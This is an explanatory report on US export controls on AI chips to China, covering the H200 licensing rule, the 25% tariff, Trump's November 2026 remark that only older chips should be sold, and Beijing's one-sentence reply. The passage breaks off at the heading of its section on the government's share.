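# Trump's remarks on selling China only older AI chips, and Beijing's reply (November 2026)

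## AI chips and the American rules on selling them to China

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Companies usually install these chips by the thousand in data centres. The most sought-after ones come from Nvidia, which designs them in the United States and buys them from a manufacturer in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips may go to China, and it has moved the limit several times, both tightening and loosening it. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump said the United States wanted only older chips sold there. Three days later China's Foreign Ministry replied that Beijing had already stated its position on American export controls. The American rules depend on a few numbers from a chip's data sheet and, more than a reader of those numbers might expect, on the discretion of one office in Washington.

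### What the chips do, and why Washington controls them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until its outputs fit the examples they have collected. Running the trained model is called inference, and it produces each answer by combining the user's text with the stored numbers. Training and inference both rely on the same simple operation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for video games, suit AI very well because they can do thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

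The chips that run chatbots can also run weapons simulations or sort surveillance footage, so American law treats them as "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, traced the controls partly to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state puts commercial advances to military use. Washington also wanted to keep its lead in chips and AI and to slow China's effort to build its own chip industry. These aims can lead to different priorities, since keeping chips from the Chinese army depends on who buys them, while keeping the American lead depends on how many are sold to anyone in China.

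### Licences, and two ways of reviewing them

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides on licences for AI chips in consultation with other agencies. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and whether a product on it needs a licence depends on why it is controlled and where it is going.

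BIS also announces in advance how it will review each class of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and judge each application on its facts. A presumption of denial is not formally a ban, but in practice it comes close. When BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, it clarified that it could still approve individual applications under such a presumption. However, the Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, cited lawyers who describe this kind of review as "effectively barring" exports.

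Under case-by-case review, officials decide each application, and approval is not guaranteed. In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed his staff to approve exports of the H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the 2026 arrangement. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to the summary by Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. This is one outlet's reporting, but it fits a system in which the same application can succeed under one set of officials and fail under another.

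### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need which treatment, BIS needs a measure of speed that works across different designs. It uses total processing performance, or TPP. The annex to a tariff proclamation of January 2026, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), gives the formula:

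TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length adjusts for this. In the annex's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

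Further instructions prevent some obvious ways of manipulating the figure. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. If it contains several processing units, their TPPs are added together. TPP excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

A chip's usefulness depends on its memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can fetch numbers from memory, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). It matters most in inference, when a language model writes its answer a fragment at a time. The chip must read through the stored numbers again for each fragment, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory is idle much of the time. The rules use the term "total DRAM bandwidth", DRAM being the standard type of working memory. The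 total includes high-bandwidth memory, the expensive stacked kind in the same package as the processor. It excludes traffic between chips, which is measured separately as interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect matters most in training, where thousands of chips work on one job and must keep exchanging results.

### How each limit produced a new chip, 2022 to 2025

From 2022 to 2025, Nvidia responded to each new export limit by designing a chip that stayed under it.

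In October 2022 BIS restricted two of Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 and the H100. According to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the rule was meant to keep cutting-edge processing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company cut the rate at which the chips exchanged data with each other from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s. This change put the chips outside the rule but left them very useful. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

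A year later, in October 2023, BIS began restricting chips by their TPP and performance density, which is roughly how much processing a chip packs into a given area of silicon. Slower links no longer exempted a chip, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. In November 2023 Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. It was an H100 with fewer processing cores, which lowered the performance BIS measured, but it kept fast, high-bandwidth memory, which BIS did not measure and which made the chip suitable for inference. The Biden administration did not object in principle to selling AI chips to China. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" there, so long as the top products stayed with the United States and its allies.

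The second Trump administration tightened this limit and then loosened it. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, which closed the gap in the rules that had allowed Nvidia to export the H20. In its next quarterly results, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter (NVIDIA, 2025).

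Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, after what Becher called intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, got the same assurance for its MI308 chip. The approvals came in August 2025, on the new condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Washington never published a regulation setting out this share, and the arrangement raised little money because Nvidia took in only about $60 million from H20s under those licences.

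The 15% share also raised a legal problem. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a federal statute bars BIS from charging for export licences.

### The H200 arrangement

The H200 belongs to Hopper, the same generation of Nvidia chips as the H100 and H20. A newer generation, Blackwell, had overtaken it by the end of 2025. *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (Reuters, 2025) described the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Unlike the A800, H800 and H20, it was a full-strength product that American companies were buying for themselves.

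On 8 December 2025 Trump (2025) announced on Truth Social, his social network, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China. He wrote that he had informed President Xi Jinping, that Xi had "responded positively", and that 25% would go to the United States, but he did not say 25% of what. He also mocked the earlier approach, saying that American companies had spent billions of dollars under it building "degraded" products "that nobody wanted".

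The regulations themselves changed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. It moved a class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers located in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, or a little over 1,300 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

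Even if a chip is within the ceilings, the exporter must certify that selling it to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

The rule also limits exports of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what the exporter has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States for use there. American shipments are counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the limit as a share of shipments, while the binding text counts total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single unaltered product. A company that had shipped 600,000 units of a chip to American customers for use in the United States by the time it applied could therefore send up to 300,000 to China and Macau.

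Under this cap, the more a chip has sold in America, the larger its starting allowance, and a chip with no American sales has none. Read literally, the rule therefore excludes a product designed only for China, as the H20 was, from case-by-case review. BIS was more direct in its summary of the rule, which limited the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The ceilings and that cut-off date together describe older chips, though neither uses the word "older".

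Before any shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States and confirm that they perform as the exporter declared. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also obtain a description of the buyer's "know your customer" checks, which verify whom the buyer is dealing with, and describe the physical security of the site. BIS also set conditions on remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. A barred military laboratory could in principle get computing power this way without importing anything. Applicants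 must therefore list every intended remote user that is located in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other countries, or that has a parent company there. A buyer that rents out computing power needs permission from BIS before giving an undisclosed user the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips. The US government issued a further rule on remote access in November 2026.

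It is doubtful how much these customer conditions achieve. The laboratory can test what a chip does, but not how a buyer in Shenzhen will use it. For that, BIS relies on the exporter's certificate, which relies on the buyer's account of its own procedures. BIS promised to confirm "relevant elements" of the certificates routinely, but the Congressional Research Service had noted months earlier that the bureau had trouble inspecting licensed users in China. The ceilings and the volume cap look easier to enforce, because BIS can check those figures in the United States.

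### The 25% tariff

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. A Chinese cloud firm could therefore seek H200s for Shanghai on better terms than for Malaysia. Because TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan, a licensed chip has to enter the United States for testing before it goes to China, which lets the US government collect money on the sale.

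On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which put a 25% duty on imports of such chips. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The importer pays the duty when a chip arrives from Taiwan, before the laboratory tests it and Nvidia sends it on to China. Importers can ordinarily reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation does not allow it for these chips.

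Almost no other importers pay the tariff, because the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, and consumer, industrial and public-sector uses in the United States. The law firm White & Case concluded in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) that a chip not bound for re-export would be unlikely to face the tariff, and that importing chips for the required test would trigger it.

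The duty also covers a narrower range of chips than the licensing rule does. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The proclamation defines two narrow performance ranges, with the H200 in the lower one and the MI325X in the upper one.

| Measure | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
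|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case licence review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| 25% tariff, lower window | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| 25% tariff, upper window | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

A chip with a TPP under 14,000, or with memory bandwidth below 4,500 GB/s, could therefore qualify for case-by-case review and owe no duty under the proclamation. If Washington took "older chips" to mean chips older than the H200, it would have to change the performance ranges the duty covers to keep collecting its 25%.

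It is unclear whether the tariff is lawful. The Congressional Research Service raised three doubts in a March 2026 analysis. First, Section 232 lets a president adjust imports, but here the government requires an import that would not otherwise happen and then taxes it, which the Service described as possibly "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Second, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Third, the Constitution's ban on export taxes may cover a duty that falls on goods only because they are on their way abroad. The administration's defenders can answer that the government collects the money on import, that it would not tax chips made in America for export to China, and that it might conceivably tax some chips for domestic use.

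The analysts did not say which side is right, and a court may never have to decide. The companies that pay the tariff have the clearest standing to challenge it, but if they won, the government could stop granting the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records.

Washington began licensing sales of small numbers of H200s in February 2026 and eventually approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those were all H200s and their customs value was close to the sale price, the tariff on them was about $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no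 longer shipping these chips.

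## What Trump said and how Beijing replied

Nvidia's announcement came in a week when the two governments were already arguing about chips and their presidents were about to meet. The main events were:

- 16 November: The US Commerce Department issued a rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries' data centres.
- 17 November: China's Foreign Ministry and its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) condemned the rule.
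- 17 November: Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China.
- 18 November: Xi Jinping addressed a business summit in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2026*.
- 19 November: Trump met Xi in Shenzhen during the leaders' meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum.
- 20 November: Trump told reporters that the United States wanted only older chips to go to China.
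- 23 November: Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answered a question about Trump's remark in one sentence.

### Trump's press conference

Trump took reporters' questions on 20 November, after his trip to Asia. AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026), a Reuters report that the Singapore site republished, gives his answers in order. A reporter first asked whether, after meeting Xi, he was considering easing the export bans on chips. "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China," Trump replied, without giving details. He later said, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." He repeated that he meant only older ones, then told the reporters that China makes chips too and that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

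Trump brought up the deal in reply to a question about chip bans, so chips were probably among the subjects under discussion. But he did not quite say that Washington was negotiating with Beijing over the sale of older chips. A "very comprehensive" deal would cover much else, and in the remarks that AsiaOne quoted he did not present the limit to older chips as one of its terms. He may have been describing an American offer, or a limit he would keep whatever the deal contained.

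Trump did not say which chips he meant. One possible definition of "older" comes from the January 2026 licensing rule, which sets performance ceilings and a cut-off date. If Trump had that rule in mind, "older" refers to a fixed list of chips, and his remark restated existing policy.

The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026) paraphrased him as wanting to sell only "older-generation" chips. That could mean a limit that rises with every product cycle, since a generation is older only by comparison with the one that follows it. Even Blackwell chips would become older-generation products once Nvidia had a successor on the market. Under such a limit, China would always be one step behind the newest American chips, whereas under a fixed ceiling the gap would widen each year.

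Trump's quoted remarks could also mean chips weaker than the H200, and restricting sales to those would take back part of what he allowed in December 2025. Either way, a remark at a press conference does not amend a regulation, so officials deciding on a licence would still have to apply the written ceilings.

Trump's indifference to whether China buys any chips is hard to reconcile with the reason he gave. If China will make its own chips when America does not sell them, and that is bad for the United States, he should care whether any are sold. "Only older" could be read as a limit on how advanced the chips can be, leaving Chinese companies to decide how many to buy, if any. This reading fits the timing, since Nvidia's shipments had already stopped, but it gives him little reason to mention Chinese production.

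Trump may also have been bargaining. A seller who appears not to need the sale can ask for more in return, and he said a larger deal was under discussion. He may also have been speaking to two American audiences, one that wants no chips sold to China and another that fears losing the market. I would not rely much on any of these readings, because the remarks were spoken and brief, and he may not have worked out how the two halves fitted together.

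The word "them" is also ambiguous. If Trump meant older chips, his warning is an argument for continuing to sell the H200 and similar chips. If he meant chips in general, it is also an argument for selling advanced ones, because China would presumably try to make those too. The News International's summary reversed his reasoning by describing strict limits on advanced chips as a way "to keep China from accelerating domestic chip production". Trump said that China would make chips if America did not sell them.

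### The question in Beijing and the one-sentence answer

At a regular Foreign Ministry briefing on 23 November, a Reuters reporter asked Guo, the spokesperson, for China's response to Trump's statement and whether China was discussing buying such chips with the United States. Guo replied that China had already made its position on US export controls clear. He did not say whether the two countries were discussing a purchase. Liu (刘, 2026) reported the exchange for Beijing Daily in *特朗普称只想向中国出售相对落后的芯片，外交部回应*.

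Reuters had asked about a possible purchase, but Guo answered about export controls. From Beijing's side, this is a natural way to take Trump's remark, since an offer to sell only older chips is also a refusal to sell newer ones. But China could object to that refusal and still accept or decline the offer, so Guo's answer did not show whether China would buy the older chips.

The reporter's question went slightly further than Trump had. In the Chinese reports, the reporter said that, according to Trump, his government was discussing "this" (就此) with China, meaning the sale of older chips. Trump's words, as quoted by AsiaOne, were about a comprehensive deal. A plain yes or no from Guo would therefore have confirmed or contradicted something Trump had only implied.

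Chinese newspapers differed over how to translate "older". Beijing Daily used 相对落后, "relatively backward". Beijing Youth Daily's (北京青年报) *特朗普称只想向中国出售较老的芯片，外交部回应* (2026) used 较老, which means "older" or "relatively old" and is much closer to Trump's English. A chip can be old without being backward, as the H200 was when Trump approved its sale. Readers of Beijing Daily could easily conclude that Washington was offering China inferior chips, rather than ones that were just not the latest.

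The two reports appeared online within five minutes of each other and gave Guo's answer in identical words. They differed only in how they paraphrased the reporter's question, so the harsher wording should not be read as an official line. Reuters raised the subject again at the Foreign Ministry's 4 December briefing, and the ministry's Chinese transcript used a third, fairly neutral expression, 旧款芯片 ("older-model chips") (外交部, 2026).

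### The position Guo was referring to

Guo did not say which earlier statement he meant. The obvious candidate is his own answer six days earlier, on 17 November, when Phoenix TV asked him about the new American rule on Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. According to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China.

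*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* contains his full answer in English. Guo accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls to interfere in trade between China and other countries and "go after China's high-tech industry". He called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American laws that reach into other countries. He added that the rule went against the two countries' common understandings, harmed Chinese companies and disrupted supply chains. He concluded that China would do "what is necessary" to protect its rights and interests.

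MOFCOM, which speaks for Beijing on trade and runs China's export controls, issued a statement the same day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and "firmly opposes" the rule. Most of its complaints matched Guo's. It asked the United States to return to settling differences through consultation, and warned that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way". Because MOFCOM controls Chinese exports, its threat is more concrete than Guo's "what is necessary", which could cover almost anything, including further protests. However, MOFCOM did not say what the countermeasures would be.

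Beijing had made the same complaint in early June, but without the threat it added in November. MOFCOM's spokesperson He Yongqian was responding to an American move to close what the Commerce Department called loopholes in its chip rules. According to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026), she said that Washington had repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security and that China had "always opposed this". She urged the United States to correct its practices and stop discriminating against China.

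The reply of 23 November was much milder. Guo made no accusations or threats and did not mention Chinese companies or supply chains. Some of the difference in wording, however, depends on the translator. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported the same 17 November answer in stronger English than the Foreign Ministry's own version. The ministry wrote that the United States was interfering in trade and going after Chinese industry, while Xinhua wrote that it was interfering "wantonly" and "unjustifiably suppressing" that industry. It is safer to compare what Guo included on each day. On the 17th he listed grievances and promised a response, while on the 23rd he only referred back to an earlier position.

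That position also did not answer Reuters' question. The June and November statements firmly opposed American controls, and the immediate issue in November was Chinese companies' dealings with third countries. Neither statement covered whether Beijing was negotiating to buy the chips that the controls allowed. On 17 November, neither Guo nor MOFCOM said whether China wanted to buy H200s, or under what conditions it would.

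### How much to read into a short answer

Guo answered other questions on 23 November at greater length than the one on chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* shows him giving Reuters three paragraphs on the UN climate conference, which had just ended without an overall deal. He spoke even longer about China's relations with South-East Asia. His one-sentence answer on chips was therefore not due to limited time or coolness towards Reuters. Either he had nothing more prepared, or he had planned to say only that.

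Guo's reply was a stock formula. At the 4 December briefing, he used nearly the same words when AFP asked about the appeal of Joshua Wong, a Hong Kong activist whom a court had sentenced to ten years in prison, saying that the ministry had already stated its position on the case. The phrase is therefore not evidence of anything particular about chips or the United States. In the Hong Kong case, however, he went on to restate the position, defending the city's legal system and its national security prosecutions, whereas on 23 November he left the position unstated. This difference slightly favours the view that he was holding back in November.

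*川普稱只想賣給中國「落後晶片」 北京弱弱地回了「這一句」*, a report by Taiwanese journalist Li (李, 2026) for the news site Newtalk, described Beijing's reply as weak in its headline and concluded that Beijing was obviously avoiding a clash with the United States over the chip trade. This is possible, since Trump and Xi had met only four days earlier and a fresh attack on American policy could have soured whatever they had discussed. But "obviously" is too strong, because the change in tone has a simpler explanation. On 17 November Beijing was responding to a new regulation with consequences for Chinese companies, while on 23 November Guo was responding to an offhand remark that changed no rule, so there was less to protest against.

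Beijing's earlier behaviour also makes tone a poor guide to its diplomacy. Two days before the presidents met, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation in the same statement. On 12 November the BBC asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, how China would react if espionage allegations involving Nvidia led to tighter technology limits. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, she accused Washington of inventing spy stories as a pretext for restrictions, then said China was ready to build a constructive relationship with the United States. Beijing used harsh words while remaining open to talks, so a mild answer is weak evidence that talks on chips were going well, or taking place at all.

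Guo's silence on the second question does not rule out such talks either. At the same 23 November briefing, a Polish reporter asked him to confirm that Prime Minister Donald Tusk would visit China in early December, as Tusk himself had said. Guo had "no information to share at the moment", but on 4 December the ministry announced that Tusk would arrive on the 7th. The Polish case shows that a spokesperson may decline to discuss something that is well advanced, though he may also decline to discuss something that does not exist.

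Reuters raised the subject again on 4 December. The day before, Jensen Huang had told a congressional hearing that the Chinese Communist Party was a threat to American national security, and had argued that American companies should be allowed to keep selling older chips to China. The reporter asked what Beijing thought of this, and whether it would affect China's attitude to Nvidia and its business there. Guo replied that China had explained its position many times, and this time added that it opposed drawing ideological lines and turning trade and technology into political and security issues. He did not comment on the sale of older chips or on Nvidia's future in China.

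Guo was more forthcoming a moment later, when China's state broadcaster asked about a China-sponsored UN resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. He said that the abuse of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain" had no public support. He did not name the United States, but the complaint was a familiar one. Less than two weeks after its one-sentence reply, the ministry still would not say whether China would buy the chips that Washington was prepared to sell.

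## The case for selling China older chips

Most Americans on either side of the debate over selling China older chips want the United States to stay ahead in AI. They disagree about whether selling Chinese companies chips like the H200 weakens that lead or helps preserve it. Trump has made parts of the case for selling in interviews and press conferences. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, has made it for longer and more fully, though his company stands to earn billions of dollars if the sales are allowed.

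### How the argument works

The argument starts from the claim that China will get computing power whether or not America sells it chips. In July 2025 Huang told Chinese state television that China's AI would keep advancing without Nvidia, according to the website Geopolitechs. He had reason to flatter that audience, but he has said much the same to Americans. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, from December 2025, reported that he shared concerns about selling AI chips to China but believed that restrictions had not slowed China down. Trump's warning on 20 November that the Chinese would make chips themselves rests on the same belief. If that belief is right, a ban affects whose chips Chinese companies use more than how much computing they do.

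Supporters of sales think it matters a great deal whose chips Chinese companies use. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retuning much of that work. A Chinese company has good reason to put off the move if it can buy from Nvidia, but if it can't, it has to switch and then has less reason to come back. Meanwhile its money goes to Huawei or another Chinese designer, which can spend it on a better chip, and its engineers help to find the faults in that designer's software. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said that America is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

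That principle alone would justify selling China everything. Huang added a second principle, that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The January 2026 licensing rule roughly follows this pattern by limiting chip performance and capping volume at half of American shipments. American developers would then train their next models on chips that their Chinese rivals could not yet buy, and the rivals would keep using American hardware at least a generation older.

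If China can easily make good chips, withholding American ones will not keep it behind, but if it can't, there is less reason to sell it any. I think the best way to resolve this tension is to say that China can make, or nearly make, something comparable to an older American chip but nothing like the newest. Refusing to sell the older chip then mainly helps Huawei, while refusing to sell the newest leaves Chinese companies with no substitute.

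Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Trump have both made remarks that fit part of this case, though neither offered evidence. Bessent said on 20 November that China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a CNBC interview three days later, transcribed in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump said that nobody could copy a chip like Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H200's generation. He contrasted it with car mats and films, which pirates copy within hours.

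The older chip must also be good enough for Chinese companies to want it. In the same December 2025 remarks, Huang said that Nvidia could not degrade the chips it sold to China because "they won't accept that", and that it should offer the most competitive chips it could. The H200 is ageing, though it is not a degraded product. Trump called it "sort of semi-obsolete" on CNBC and said there was "not even a big market for it", and Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China. Beijing's limits on imports may explain some of that. But if Chinese companies simply don't want H200s, offering them is fairly safe and won't keep those companies on American hardware or take revenue from Huawei.

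### Why "older" is a moving line

On the evening of 18 November, American time, shortly before meeting Xi, Trump gave Fox News a live interview from Shenzhen, which the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted the next day. Asked about chips, he said that in "two years or three years" he would tell Nvidia to "go ahead" and sell Blackwell chips to China, because by then the company would "have something else". ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) pointed out that this could happen after his presidency ends in January 2029, which Trump acknowledged by adding "if I were here". Two years after the interview, he would have about two months left in office.

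This makes it more likely that when Trump said "older chips" two days later, he meant a limit that moves with each new generation rather than a fixed list.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of chips is three times as fast as the one before. If China may always buy the generation just behind the newest, the best American chip it can buy will always be a third as fast as the newest one. If the limit instead stays where it is, that fraction falls to a ninth after one more generation and to a twenty-seventh after another. A moving limit keeps China's relative disadvantage constant, but it also triples the speed of the chips China can buy each time it moves.

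Selling China only older chips may be enough if Washington's aim is to keep a steady lead in a commercial race to build the best models. If Washington is more worried about a particular use, such as weapons design or an AI system that can break into computer networks, it has to consider whether China has enough computing power for that use. A limit that rises as newer chips come out would only delay China from reaching that level, by however many years the lag lasts.

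Trump has not said how long that should be, or what would end it. His remarks in the days after the Fox interview varied with the question:

- On 23 November he told CNBC that Nvidia could sell "the 200s and older" but not Blackwell.
- On 29 November, when reporters asked whether China should have access to Blackwell, he answered "No, not to Blackwell", according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). He also said that two new Nvidia chips would make Blackwell obsolete "fairly soon".
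- On 1 December he suggested that he was not against selling Blackwell once newer chips arrived, when it would be "somewhat obsolete or older", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, reported from AFP's account.

These answers are consistent if Trump means "not yet", but "superseded" and "in two or three years" may refer to quite different dates. *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already introduced Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If one newer generation were enough, Blackwell would already be close to qualifying. On 29 November, Trump may have been thinking of Vera Rubin or something later, but he gave no names or launch dates.

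He has also given very different estimates of the American lead, and the case for eventually selling Blackwell to China depends heavily on how long that lead is. On CNBC he said he used to hear that Blackwell was ten years ahead, then that it might be "2, 3, 4 years". Six days later he was back to ten. If the lead is ten years, selling Blackwell in three would give China those chips about seven years before it could make anything similar, which gives Washington a stronger reason to wait. If the lead is three years, the sale would give China little beyond what it could soon make itself, and would still take business from Chinese chipmakers.

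Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and he credited Trump with taking a "very firm line". This is true of Nvidia's chips, but AMD's MI325X is also eligible under the licensing rule and beats the H200 on both of the rule's measures. Bessent was probably thinking of Nvidia, which was in the news.

BIS would have to raise its ceilings to allow Blackwell sales to China. Nvidia has asked for permission to sell the chips there, but the administration has not approved the request, according to Bloomberg reporting that EconoTimes relayed. Bessent, who had earlier voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". If so, Trump's offhand remarks are a better guide to future rules than a president's usually are.

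Congress may take the near-term decision away from Trump. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill from Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, would block sales of Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The bill conflicts less with Trump's Fox interview than it seems to. If it passed in December 2026 and Congress did not extend it, the ban could end in mid-2028, a few months before the earliest date he mentioned in Shenzhen.

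Trump may have been improvising, but the case for sales does imply that the limit on which chips China can buy should rise over time. As Chinese chips improve, the H200 becomes less competitive, and at some point Chinese companies will stop wanting it even if Beijing lets them buy it. Anyone who wants to keep them on American hardware will then have a reason to offer something better. Opponents can fairly reply that a policy of selling only older chips has no obvious stopping point short of Nvidia's newest.

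### What Huang told Congress

Huang is Nvidia's chief executive again, although some November reports call him the former one. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), he stepped down on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company until the board reinstated him on 23 November. PBS News' *Why Trump pushed for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026) reported that he had resigned after his extramarital affairs became public, that one of the women was suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, and that Trump personally pushed for his return. Huang has told the Senate that he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Nvidia said its independent directors would continue their investigation.

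On 1 December, eight days after his return, Huang answered questions under oath from the leaders of two House committees, who released the transcript on 4 December. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and said the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year.

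Huang's $100 billion is far more than the H200 has brought in. Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, which would come to $9.6 billion over a year, about a tenth of his figure. He was presumably describing what American companies could earn if neither government restricted them. If so, his figure supports selling China much more than older chips, and it overstates what Trump's present policy could recover.

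Huang did not argue for abolishing the controls. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) includes an excerpt in which he accepted the need to fight smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips. In his written Senate statement, he says that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply. The two Republican chairmen accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. According to their summary, he said he would sell chips even to a company involved in a genocide if the law allowed it. That case is extreme, but it follows from his general position. If Nvidia will sell whatever is legal, the argument for selling older chips depends on the government correctly judging which ones are safe.

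The committees also wanted to know on whose behalf Huang was arguing. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but denied that they had asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). Nvidia's own interest in the Chinese market is enough to explain his lobbying.

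### The government's share

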